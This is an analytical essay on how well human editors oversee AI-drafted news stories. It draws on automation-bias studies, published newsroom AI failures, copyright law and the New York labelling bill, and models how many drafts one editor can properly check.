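These numbers are only an illustration, because searching a picture differs from checking a text. A reader goes through a text in order, so she is less likely to skip part of it. But an invented quotation is harder to recognize than a hammer, because it looks like a real one. The idea of quitting early still fits the work well. An editor who has followed 200 links, all of which supported the draft, has learned that links are usually fine and may not open the next one.

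Researchers have had little success with simple remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. In a newsroom, that would mean planting known errors in some drafts. This remedy also led people to report more targets that weren't there, so editors might hold up more correct stories. In another experiment, people who could take back their last answer corrected many of their misses, which apparently came from answering too fast. A delay of a minute or two between approval and publication would give an editor the same chance.

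### People checking AI output

There seems to be no published experiment in which working editors checked AI-generated drafts containing a known number of errors, so there is no detection rate for newsroom review from a controlled test. The closest evidence comes from a small field study of journalists and from experiments in which other people checked other kinds of AI output.

Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five student journalists for 14 weeks. The students used a tool built on GPT-4, now an old model, to turn news articles into scripts for short videos, which they then performed on camera. An editor from the journalism faculty reviewed every video and recorded its problems. She traced to the AI 11 of the 15 major problems (those that required filming the whole video again) and 15 of the 19 minor ones.

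The students had spoken these lines aloud, so they can't have overlooked them. One script used "a little bird told me" in place of a source. When the editor asked why they had kept such phrases, the students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool in a shorter study also accepted poor suggestions. Wang and colleagues suggest that journalists who are new to making this kind of video treat the AI as the expert.

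The students were not careless. They rewrote about half of each script, and their later videos needed fewer changes. The figures overstate the AI's share of the blame, because the students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, and the editor counted a factual error as the AI's if the AI had drafted the script. Many of the problems concerned tone, such as a story that sounded like an advertisement. The study gives no detection rate for the editor, because nobody checked what she had missed. It does support having a reviewer who did not work on the draft, because the editor noticed faults that the people who had worked on it had accepted.

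In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American adults to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction when they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

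Newsroom software often creates the same imbalance. An editor can approve the Norwick draft by pressing one button, but to correct the claim about the grant she has to ring the council and rewrite the sentence. An outlet could reduce the difference by making approval take some effort, for instance by asking her to enter the source for each figure. A bonus for every error found probably would not help much.

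Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor in the same experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more. Beck and colleagues could not assign these attitudes at random, so it is uncertain whether making an editor more sceptical would make her a better reviewer. But it seems unwise to tell her not to worry about errors. A negotiator for McClatchy told the union at *The Sacramento Bee* that the company's rewriting tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). A reviewer who believes that has little reason to compare the names and figures with the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs instead.

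Doctors who can choose whether to use AI-written replies to patients seem to reject the obviously bad ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The used drafts were less likely to contain the wrong patient's name or data, but 1.1 percentage points more likely to leave out advice to seek urgent care. That difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 messages, so the evidence is weak, but it fits with a missing warning being harder to notice than a wrong name.

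Explanations from the AI don't reliably help reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely on the machine too much, and other research in which they reduced over-reliance by making the answer easy to verify. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten language-model answers to maths and reading questions. Some answers had highlights marking the facts they relied on. The highlights made checking faster and helped people recognise correct answers, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

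Source links could have the same drawback. In a study that CJR describes, news users scanned an AI system's citations for familiar names such as CNN and took them as a sign of credibility, often without clicking. Editors are presumably more careful, but a draft with a link after every sentence looks as if someone has already checked it.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds no consistent effect on automation bias across studies, although Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stuck more closely to a machine's suggestion when they had less time. This uncertainty matters less for a newsroom than it seems, because an editor with one minute cannot ring the council clerk to check a claim, even if time pressure doesn't affect her judgement.

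### The case against relying on review

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks findings like these undermine many laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in criminal justice or welfare. Lawmakers assume that officials can recognise bad recommendations and overrule them. Green argues that research mostly shows people do this poorly, following bad recommendations and overruling good ones.

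Green then argues that an oversight rule can do harm even when everyone obeys it. An agency that wants to buy a doubtful system can reassure the public by promising that a human will make the final decision, and so adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended. When the system fails, the official who approved its recommendation takes the blame instead of the people who bought it. Green wants the agency to show first that the system is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in practice, and then to submit both claims for public approval.

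The European labelling rule is open to much the same criticism, because it exempts reviewed drafts. A review that catches most errors serves readers better than a warning label. But if the reviewer examines each draft in good faith and still catches few errors, the publisher has followed the rule and readers have lost the warning for little in return.

Part of Green's remedy fits newspapers badly. Few people would want a public body to approve a newsroom's tools, since that body could punish a paper for its politics. But a publisher could apply Green's main test itself before it starts using a tool, by asking whether it would publish the tool's drafts if the reviewer caught only half of the faulty ones. If not, it needs to know what the reviewer catches.

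Green's factual premise is also less secure for text than for the risk scores that many officials receive. The Norwick editor has a document that shows the draft is wrong, while an official who sees a defendant's score of seven out of ten has no document that shows the score is wrong. Reviewers can do very well where errors are common and easy to recognise. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who finds a serious error in most notes expects one in the next, and a misheard word often makes no sense. Errors in a fluent news draft from a current model are less common and harder to recognise, which makes the draft harder to review.

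### Designs that might help

If automation bias comes partly from seeing the machine's answer first, one remedy is to make the reviewer form her own view before she sees it. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance.

A recent medical trial is less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose with the help of a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors could consult the AI from the start, while others had to write down their own assessment before seeing its suggestions. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

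In the trial, however, the AI alone scored higher than either group, so a doctor usually gained by agreeing with it. A newsroom needs reviewers who notice the few occasions when agreeing with a machine draft is a mistake. Forcing them to think first could help them do so, even if it lowered their average score. Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the doctor's answer when the AI had been given that answer first. An editor who wants a second opinion from a checking program should therefore not tell it what she thinks beforehand.

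For a news story, judging first would mean reading the source before the draft. The Norwick editor would open the agenda, note the four or five facts that any story about the pool must include, and then read the draft. She would be more likely to see "applied", and she could also notice anything the draft had left out. A draft gives no sign of what it omits, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues about legal documents. Reading the source first is a quicker, partial way to redo the work. It is practical for a ten-page agenda but much less so for a three-hour recording.

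Checking claim by claim has somewhat better support. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) presents a tool that splits each sentence of an AI summary into separate claims, links each claim to the relevant passages, and labels whether those passages support it. In a user study, people verified summaries better with this tool than with ordinary citations and a panel of sources. The tool also arranged the documents on a kind of map, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from splitting the sentences. An AI system does the splitting and labelling and can make mistakes, so the tool shows the original sentence beside the claims.

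Splitting the sentence about the grant into separate claims would have helped. "A state grant will pay $400,000 of the cost" contains at least two claims, one about the amount and one about whether the money is certain. The editor checked the amount and treated the whole sentence as verified. If the software had prompted her to check separately whether the state had approved the grant, she would have needed more than the figure to answer.

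*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review court debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. They decide whether the file meets each legal requirement, such as a correct balance and address. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 6%, errors about the balance fell by 62%, and the time for each requirement fell by more than a quarter. However, a debt case has a fixed list of requirements, while somebody has to draw up a new list for every news story. The experiment shows that AI can help people check documents, but it provides little evidence about automation bias towards a machine's own text, because the files were not AI-written drafts.

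An outlet could combine these designs at modest cost. The reviewer would read the source first and confirm each important claim separately, and the software would make correcting a claim about as easy as approving it. Nobody has tested this combination on editors, so an outlet that adopted it would have to test whether it worked.

### Four published failures

None of these designs helps if nobody examines the text, as happened with the summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried in May 2025. More than half of the books on the list did not exist, Fortune (2025) reports. The list was part of "Heat Index", a special section that also ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Marco Buscaglia, who wrote the list with the help of AI, said he normally checks such material but had not this time. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section, according to The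 A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop*.

It is unclear whether anybody at King Features, the syndicate that supplied the section, looked at the list before the newspapers printed it. By its own account, the *Sun-Times* newsroom did not review it at all. An editor could have found the fault without special training or software by searching for the first few titles. The paper lacked a rule requiring somebody in its newsroom to approve everything that appears under its name, including material it buys.

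If its own account is right, the technology site CNET is the clearest example of a review that failed. From November 2022, it published 77 short articles, mostly personal finance explainers, written with the help of an AI tool, and told readers that an editor had checked them. Connie Guglielmo, then the editor-in-chief, said that editors had outlined the articles and had edited and added to the AI's drafts. After outsiders pointed out mistakes in January 2023, the site corrected 41 of the 77.

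One article said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. An editor could have caught this with simple arithmetic, without consulting a source. But the error was easy to miss because the sentence was fluent and $10,300 was the correct new balance. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but so is a quick edit by someone who never meant to check the sums. Today's systems seldom make this mistake, so editors are less likely to look for it.

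The invented quotations in Benj Edwards's story for Ars Technica, which the site retracted in February 2026, are harder to classify. A reporter, not a machine, drafted the article, so an editor may not have known that it contained any AI-generated text. What the editor checked, if anything, is not publicly known. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* treats the case as a failure of the outlet's editorial system and points out that invented material can look just like ordinary reporting to an editor.

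Readers sometimes find invented quotations that an outlet has missed. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (March 2026) describes how Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of an article in the Dutch press about an issue of CJR. The article contained AI-generated quotations, one of them attributed to the CJR writer herself, and its author apologised.

The Daily Beast, an American news site, used AI to write "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's safeguards. An editor can read 150 words in less than a minute, but comparing them with the original story takes longer. It is unclear whether anyone made that comparison for the faulty summary, so the review may have failed or may never have happened. A record of who had opened the summary, and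 what they had checked it against, would show which.

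## Whether approval without edits is enough

When an editor approves a machine draft exactly as the system wrote it, it is tempting to conclude that she had no control over it at all. The argument goes like this:

- An editor who controls a text makes a difference to it.
- A text that she approves unedited is no different from the system's draft.
- So she did not control it.

The claim about the unedited text is true by definition, so the argument depends on the claim that control must make a difference to the text. That claim fairly describes rewriting, but an editor also decides whether a story runs. If no draft can run without her approval, she affects what her outlet publishes even when she approves a story unchanged, because readers would not have seen it if she had refused.

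But an editor who approves a draft without opening it also causes the story to run. If causing an outcome were enough for control, a bank employee who clicks "confirm" on every loan refusal would control the refusals. The argument against unedited approval fails, but defending the practice takes more than pointing out that the editor pressed the button.

### Two editors and the same correct draft

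Suppose all ten claims in the draft about the Norwick swimming pool are correct, because the state approved the grant shortly after the council published its agenda. Two newspapers receive the draft. At one, Ines reads the agenda and makes the necessary phone calls, including one to the state about the grant. She finds that everything is correct, so she approves the draft unchanged. At the other, Paul approves the draft without opening it.

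If control requires edits, neither Ines nor Paul had control, because both approved their stories without edits. That is unfair to Ines, who did the fact-checking that the European Commission expects of a human reviewer. If any approval is enough, both editors had control, which is absurd in Paul's case. The two published stories are identical, so comparing them can't show which editor had control.

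The editors differ in what they would have done if the draft had been wrong. If the state had still been considering the grant, Ines would have learned this from her call and changed "will pay", while Paul would have published the error. This suggests a *counterfactual test*. A reviewer controls a draft if the check she actually made would have led her to correct or stop it, had it contained the kind of fault the system might plausibly produce.

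A reviewer who approves an article without edits is like a driving instructor in a car with dual controls whose pupil drives so well that she never touches her brake. The instructor supervised the drive if she was watching the road and would have braked for a cyclist, but not if she was asleep, even though the brake was within reach and the car took the same route.

The test refers to the check the reviewer actually made, because a reviewer may have the skill to catch errors and still not look for them. Paul may be a very good editor, and he may be right that he would have caught a false claim about the grant if he had looked into it. But he didn't review this draft, so no fault in it, however glaring, could have changed his decision.

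The reviewer must also be able to act on what she finds. Suppose Ines's manager would have published the draft over her objection without listening to her reasons. Her check would have found the error, but readers would still have seen it. An editor can therefore check a draft well and still fail the test because she lacks authority.

No check catches everything. If the council had put a false figure in its own agenda, Ines might well have missed it, and few people would say she had failed to review the story. A fairer test is whether a reviewer would catch the faults that generative systems are known to produce, such as invented quotations, wrong figures and claims stated more firmly than their source supports. Even by that test, control is a matter of degree, since Ines would have caught a wrong vote count but perhaps not the missing background about Harlow Builders' late library. An editor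 who reads only the draft can catch only the faults visible in it, so she controls the story's arithmetic and style but very little of its factual content.

Ines didn't choose the story's angle or the order of its paragraphs, but she could have changed both, and after checking the facts she decided that the story should run as it was. A critic could object that she only held control in reserve while the system chose every word. But editors make the same decision about clean copy from good reporters, and nobody concludes that those stories had no editor. Her newspaper still shouldn't say that she wrote the story, since the angle, order and wording weren't hers. She also has to check the Norwick draft more thoroughly than a trusted colleague's copy, even if she ends up making no edits, because a reporter has already examined her own copy and nobody had examined this draft before Ines did.

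The harder, practical problem is that nobody can observe what Ines would have done with a faulty draft, and Paul can claim to have made the same decisions. But anyone can see an edit by comparing the published story with the draft, which is the best reason for a rule that requires edits.

### Why a rule requiring edits would fail

Suppose an outlet required at least one human edit to every machine draft. Software could check compliance instantly, but Paul could comply almost as quickly by deleting a comma. If the outlet required twenty changed words, he could swap "but" for "however" and "about" for "roughly" until he reached twenty, and still not know whether the council had voted to close the pool.

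Edits can also introduce errors into correct copy. The Norwick draft correctly says that Harlow Builders made the lowest of three bids. An editor who has to change something might write that Harlow "won the contract", which is shorter and livelier but false if the council hasn't yet chosen a builder. She might change "a third of the cost" to "nearly a third", although the grant covers exactly a third, or correct the grammar in Amey's quotes. Each of these edits would satisfy the rule but make the story less accurate. If she makes them after her calls, they may go unchecked.

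Heavy editing is not good evidence of control either, because a person can spend an hour improving the style of a text without asking whether it is true. The student journalists whom Wang and colleagues followed edited their scripts heavily and still let through problems that came from the AI. CNET's account says its editors did the same.

A quota, such as a rule that editors must change at least one draft in ten, lets editors leave some correct drafts unchanged, but it becomes less reasonable as the system improves. If only one draft in a hundred is faulty, an editor with 100 drafts can make one useful correction and has to invent nine more. If the outlet counted only edits that correct a real fault, deleting commas would no longer count, but an editor who received only good drafts would have no honest way to meet the quota.

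Some edits are still useful evidence that an editor checked the facts. If she changed "will pay" to "may pay" and the staff report shows that the grant had only been applied for, she almost certainly opened the report or called somebody. We can learn almost nothing about her checking from one unedited draft, but we can learn a good deal if she has made no edits across a large number of drafts.

### What a run of unedited approvals shows

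Suppose Paul approves 50 drafts in a row without changing or delaying any of them. All 50 may have been good. The probability of this depends on the fault rate, *p*, and the detection rate, *d*.

A draft is faulty with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches a fault with probability *d*. She intervenes only when she catches a fault, so she intervenes in any one draft with probability *pd* and leaves it alone with probability 1 − *pd*. If the drafts are independent, she leaves all *n* of them alone with probability (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

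If 10% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of leaving 50 drafts in a row unedited. The chance is about 8% (0.95^50) for a reviewer who catches half of the faulty drafts, and 100% for one who never looks. The table also shows how long a run of unedited drafts must be before its probability falls below 5%.

| Fault rate | Detection rate | Chance of no intervention in 50 drafts | Length of run with a chance below 5% |
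|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.5% | 29 drafts |
| 10% | 50% | 8% | 59 drafts |
| 1% | 100% | 61% | 299 drafts |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 drafts |

If 10% of the drafts are faulty, Paul almost certainly misses some faults. If his outlet has a better system and only 1% of its drafts are faulty, we would expect the same record even from a perfect reviewer.

The 0.5% figure is the chance that a perfect reviewer would have a clean run, not the chance that a reviewer with a clean run is perfect. Estimating how likely Paul is to read his drafts also requires knowing how common unread approval is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 reviewers approve everything unread, and the other 900 catch every fault. At a fault rate of 10%, all of the 100 would have a clean run of 50 drafts, but only about five of the 900 would, so a reviewer with a clean run would have about a 96% chance of being one who doesn't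 read. If the 900 caught only half of the faulty drafts, about 69 of them would have a clean run, and that chance would fall to 59%. If the fault rate were 1% and the 900 caught every fault, it would be 16%.

A run of approvals also can't show whether the system is good or the reviewer is poor, because the formula depends only on *p* times *d*. A perfect reviewer whose system has a fault rate of 2% has a 36% chance of approving 50 drafts without edits, and so does a reviewer who catches only one faulty draft in five from a system with a fault rate of 10%. To tell these cases apart, somebody else has to measure the fault rate, for instance by fully checking a random sample of drafts against their sources. An estimate based on reviewers' corrections, such as the one in ten at *Bergens Tidende*, is closer to *pd* than to *p*.

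The count of interventions must include rejections. If an editor receives 56 drafts, rejects six and publishes the other 50 unchanged, she has intervened six times, but a list of her published stories would show only 50 unedited approvals. Similarly, the clinicians who received AI-written replies to patients discarded most of them, so a record of only the drafts they used would miss most of their decisions. Holding a draft until a source calls, returning it with instructions or replacing a misleading photograph should also count.

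Token edits should not count as evidence of editorial control. A reviewer who catches no errors but randomly deletes a comma from about one draft in five would have about a one in 70,000 chance of going 50 drafts without a change. Her record would look far more active than that of a careful reviewer who changes only what is wrong.

The assumption that drafts are independent is often false in a newsroom, because drafts from the same prompt or data feed tend to share faults. If a feed works perfectly on nine days out of ten and garbles every story on the tenth, its fault rate is 10%, but a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of a day without interventions, however many drafts she handles. The formula also assumes that the fault and detection rates are constant, but reviewers tire, some subjects are harder than others, and an editor may be much better at spotting clumsy sentences than invented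 quotations. It also assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct draft. Most editors sometimes do, which makes a run without interventions less likely.

Anyone who searches an editor's record for runs of drafts approved without edits will find some. An editor who reviews 5,000 drafts a year handles 100 batches of 50. If one draft in ten is faulty and she catches half of the faulty ones, about eight of those batches will have no edits by chance alone. A manager should therefore choose which batch to examine before seeing the results. If that batch has no edits, the manager has a good reason to look more closely at how the editor works, but still can't tell from the batch which of the 50 drafts she read, or whether she read any.

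### Authorship is a separate question

Another argument against unedited approval comes from copyright law, but it relies on a different meaning of "control". American copyright officials use the word to mean control over how a work expresses its ideas. An editor can decide whether a story runs without having that kind of control, so even if no human wrote an unedited draft, it doesn't follow that no human controlled it.

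Copyright in the United States protects original expression by human authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) explains how the Office, which registers copyrights, applies this rule to generative AI. The Office concluded that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, or material in which a human had too little control over the expressive elements. A person can own the copyright in her creative changes to the output, in her creative selection or arrangement of it, and in her own writing if it is still perceptible in the output. Whether her contribution is large enough depends on the case.

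Writing a prompt isn't enough by itself. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office limiting this conclusion to "current generally available technology". AI systems can leave out things the user asked for and add things she didn't, and the same prompt can produce different outputs. The Office also draws on older disputes about commissioned work. In one, an organisation conceived a sculpture and gave detailed directions to the artist who made it. The courts treated the artist as an author, and an appeals court held that commissioning and directing the work did not make the organisation one as well.

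Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag take a different view of prompts. They told the Office that a person who instructs a system in enough detail should count as the author if the output reflects her original conception. Their argument might help a reporter who plans a story closely and has AI write it up. Under the Office's own approach, she may also have a claim if whole sentences she supplied remain in the draft, even if nobody edited it afterwards.

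Ines has no copyright claim because she contributed phone calls and confirmed facts, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) that copyright protects neither facts nor effort alone. If Paul had written a witty new opening without checking anything, he could probably claim copyright in that part of the story, but Ines would still have the better claim to have reviewed it.

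The leading court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it had generated, listing the machine as the sole author (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the refusal because only humans can be authors under the Copyright Act. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, which left the ruling in place (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

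The ruling is quite narrow. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that Thaler had waived his alternative argument, that he was the author because he had created the machine. The court therefore left open whether a person can be the author of a work she used AI to generate, as the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* points out. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the human-author rule "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*).

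A federal court in Colorado may soon rule on the question Millett left open. The artist Jason Allen is suing the Copyright Office for refusing to register a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. In January 2026 the Office maintained that refining or curating AI output does not qualify a work for copyright unless the applicant limits the claim to his own contributions (The Fashion Law, *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, 2026). Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the case was still pending on 25 November (Myers, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*, 2026). A victory for Allen could help journalists who direct an AI system closely, but it would probably not help Ines, who saw the Norwick draft only after the system had finished it.

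### The copyright exception in the New York bill

Authorship matters for New York's proposed label because the FAIR News Act exempts any content that is "eligible for copyright registration." State senators kept this exemption from the original print when they deleted the review duty in print A, and the same sentence is in print B, which the legislature passed.

If the bill becomes law, Ines's newspaper will probably have to label the Norwick story. She verified every claim in it, but the system wrote every sentence, so in the Copyright Office's view little or nothing in it can be registered. The bill's drafters seem to have accepted from the start that a reviewed story could still need a label. Section 1154 of the original print required a human to review AI content before an outlet could publish it "with the disclosure", so a reviewed story would normally have carried the label too. In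 the EU, by contrast, a proper review can be a reason to leave the label off. Section 1154 also left it unclear whether a story exempt from the label needed a reviewer at all.

The exception may be very wide. According to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update*, nearly all broadcast content is eligible for copyright, so the law may have little practical effect. This is plausible if "content" means a whole news bulletin. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI* (2025), the Copyright Office accepts that a film with AI-generated special effects is copyrightable as a whole even if the effects alone are not. A bulletin with human presenters and one AI-written item could qualify in the same way.

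It is less plausible if "content" means the AI-written item. The label applies only to content that AI has substantially created, and it would be odd to apply that description to the item but judge eligibility by the whole bulletin. On the narrower reading, the item needs a label wherever it appears. The bill doesn't define "content", so the courts may have to decide what it means.

The association opposes the bill even though it expects the exemption to cover most of its members' work. One of its objections is that a station could be liable because of the tool it used, even if the story was accurate. Ines's newspaper, for example, could face a penalty for leaving the label off the Norwick story, which had no errors. The association also worries about stories from national or international suppliers, because a local station may not know that AI wrote them and could break the labelling rule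 even if its editor checked every fact.

Editors would often have to guess whether a story is eligible for copyright, because the Copyright Office examines a work only when somebody applies to register it. The office asks applicants to disclose AI material that is more than minimal and to describe what the human contributed. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works that included AI material, but only for the human part. For one comic book, the registration covers the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but excludes the individual images that Midjourney generated. The bill doesn't specify whether a news story counts as eligible when only part of it can be copyrighted.

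That gap would give outlets a new reason to make edits that have nothing to do with accuracy. Deleting a comma wouldn't qualify a story for copyright, but the Supreme Court said in *Feist* that even a slight amount of creativity is enough, so a single original paragraph would probably qualify. If a court held that one such paragraph made the whole story eligible, Paul could write a new opening for a draft he had not checked and publish it without a label, while Ines would still have to label her story.

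## How many stories one editor can oversee

Ines could check the Norwick story properly because she had time to read the agenda and make her calls. If her newspaper had given her 60 drafts that day, she would have had eight minutes for each and would probably have worked more like Paul. The New York bills set no maximum number of stories per editor, so a newsroom that wants one has to base it on how long a proper check takes.

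### Fifty-two articles under one byline

Press Gazette reports that the business news site Quartz published at least 52 articles by Cris Tolomia on 8 October 2026, and puts Tolomia's output at around 20,000 words a day. The subjects range from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and most of the articles are rewritten from other sources. Quartz once employed more than 200 people, but almost all the remaining staff lost their jobs when Redbrick, a Canadian software company, bought it in 2025.

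Quartz tells its readers that AI may draft and edit copy or even manage "entire publishing workflows", but "always with human editorial oversight from Quartz journalists". Quartz, Redbrick and Tolomia did not reply to Press Gazette's questions, so it is unclear what Tolomia does. The byline may belong to whoever prompts the system, reviews the drafts, or does both, and colleagues without a byline may share the checking.

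Press Gazette also ran three of the articles through its own AI detector, which scored two as 100% AI-generated and the third as 85.2%. These scores are weak evidence. Greger (2026) reports in *Ni av ti rettede Adresseavisen-kommentarer får fullt KI-utslag* that nine out of ten corrected columns from the Norwegian newspaper *Adresseavisen* got a full AI score, although their author says that a human wrote every first draft. If that is true, the detector either made mistakes or picked up later AI editing. Even a perfect detector could not show whether anyone had checked a text, and Quartz already admits that it uses AI heavily. The number of articles is more informative, because checking takes time.

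### Original stories, rewrites and summaries

Other outlets' figures are hard to compare with Quartz's, because a summary of a finished article takes much less checking than an original story.

Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine *Fortune*, is probably the best-known journalist who works with AI drafts. The magazine brought him back in summer 2025 to test AI on breaking news, according to Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* (2025). He published more stories in six months than any of his colleagues did in a year, and he published seven on one Wednesday in February 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile that The Currency republished. He often gives an AI system a press release or an analyst's note and then edits the article it writes.

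Seven stories in eight hours gives Lichtenberg nearly 70 minutes for each, including the time he spends finding material and writing. In Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he says he is the last person to judge every word, which means a lot of "hyper-speed checking" of numbers and quotations against documents. His editor-in-chief says most of the stories are at least half Lichtenberg's own work. Seven is a high number for a reporter, but it is less than a seventh of the number of stories that ran under Tolomia's name on 8 October.

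*The Independent*'s Bulletin service publishes summaries of at most 140 words, which an AI system condenses from articles by the newspaper or news agencies, according to Maher (2025), in *Independent launching AI-powered news service for ‘time-poor audiences’*. The newspaper hired seven people to staff the service. Its chief executive, Christian Broughton, says the editor who handles the original article also edits the summary. The reporter approves it too, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2025).

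These conditions suit a quick check but do not guarantee a careful one. Chloe Hubbard, the newspaper's UK editor, said in April 2025 that a journalist checks whether the AI has got anything wrong, "which it doesn't do". Yet the sample story shown in *Independent says readers ‘often prefer’ stories on new AI ‘Bulletin’* (Maher, 2025) begins with the claim that "Former President Trump" is about to impose new tariffs. Trump was the sitting president, and a former president cannot impose tariffs, so an editor could have caught the mistake without opening the original.

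Broughton now says that editors who use the newspaper's AI tools are "six times more economically productive", Press Gazette reports. He did not say how he measured this. The figure may reflect revenue as well as output, so it doesn't mean that one editor can check six times as many stories.

Reach, the British newspaper publisher, mostly uses AI for rewrites. Hornsby explains in *How we're using AI at Reach* that the company's Mantis software began in 2019 as an advertising tool, while its journalists rewrote stories with a separate tool, Guten. The newer Mantis Scribe rewrites one story for several of the company's sites and also drafts stories from long documents, such as the planning file that mentioned the café. Reach has not said how many Scribe drafts one journalist handles. Maher (2024) reports in *Reach using AI to speed up 'ripping'* that when Reach introduced Guten, two journalists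 said their teams had to use it to produce five stories a day between them. One said it could write an article in five minutes. Reach told its staff to treat Guten as a junior reporter whose copy an experienced editor has to check.

### A time budget

The number of stories an editor can check in a day depends on how long she works and how long each story takes:

stories per day = working minutes ÷ (reading time + claims × minutes per claim + editing time)

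An editor who reviews 52 stories in an eight-hour shift has about nine minutes for each. Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. At that speed, 20,000 words take about 84 minutes, so one person could easily read everything that runs under Tolomia's name in a day.

Checking the stories would take much longer than reading them. If each story contains ten checkable claims, as the Norwick draft does, and each claim takes two minutes to check, a story needs 20 minutes of checking and less than two of reading. An editor could then handle about 22 stories a day, before any editing. Reading and checking all 52 would take nearly 19 hours.

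All of these figures except the reading speed are assumptions. The table shows how the limit varies as those assumptions change. It uses stories of about 385 words, the average length if Tolomia's 20,000 words made up 52 articles.

| Working minutes | Claims per story | Minutes per claim | Minutes of editing | Stories per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| 480 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 41 |
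| 480 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| 360 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 480 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 480 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 72 |

The row with 360 minutes is probably the most realistic for a full check, because editors also take breaks, answer messages and go to meetings. The only row that allows 52 stories assumes five claims per story, one minute per claim and no corrections. With ten claims per story, an editor checking 52 stories would have about 46 seconds per claim.

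Experienced editors may object that two minutes is too slow. Lichtenberg says that even before AI he edited dozens of stories and checked hundreds of statistics a day. If he checked 300 in an eight-hour day, he had at most 96 seconds for each. But the people whose copy he edited had presumably looked at their own sources, and he says his brain sometimes gets tired.

Older newsroom ratios are much lower, though they are only a rough guide. According to Digiday, *Forbes* published nearly 300 pieces a day in 2019 with an editorial staff of nearly 150, or about two pieces per staff member. Outside contributors wrote most of the pieces, and many of the staff presumably did work other than editing.

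The number of stories one editor can oversee depends most on the kind of draft. For the Norwick story, an editor might need a minute to check each of the five claims in the agenda and five minutes for each of five phone calls, including the one about the grant. For a rewrite, she might read an 800-word source as well as the draft and spend 15 seconds comparing each of ten claims. A 140-word summary might contain five claims. These estimates don't include editing.

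| Draft | Minutes per draft | Drafts in 480 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original story, such as Norwick | 32 | 15 |
| Rewrite of an 800-word source | 7.5 | 64 |
| Summary of an 800-word article she has not read | 5 | 92 |
| Summary of an article she has just edited | 2 | 261 |

The last figure is misleading because she might edit only a dozen articles a day, and the 261st summary would be about an article she had never seen.
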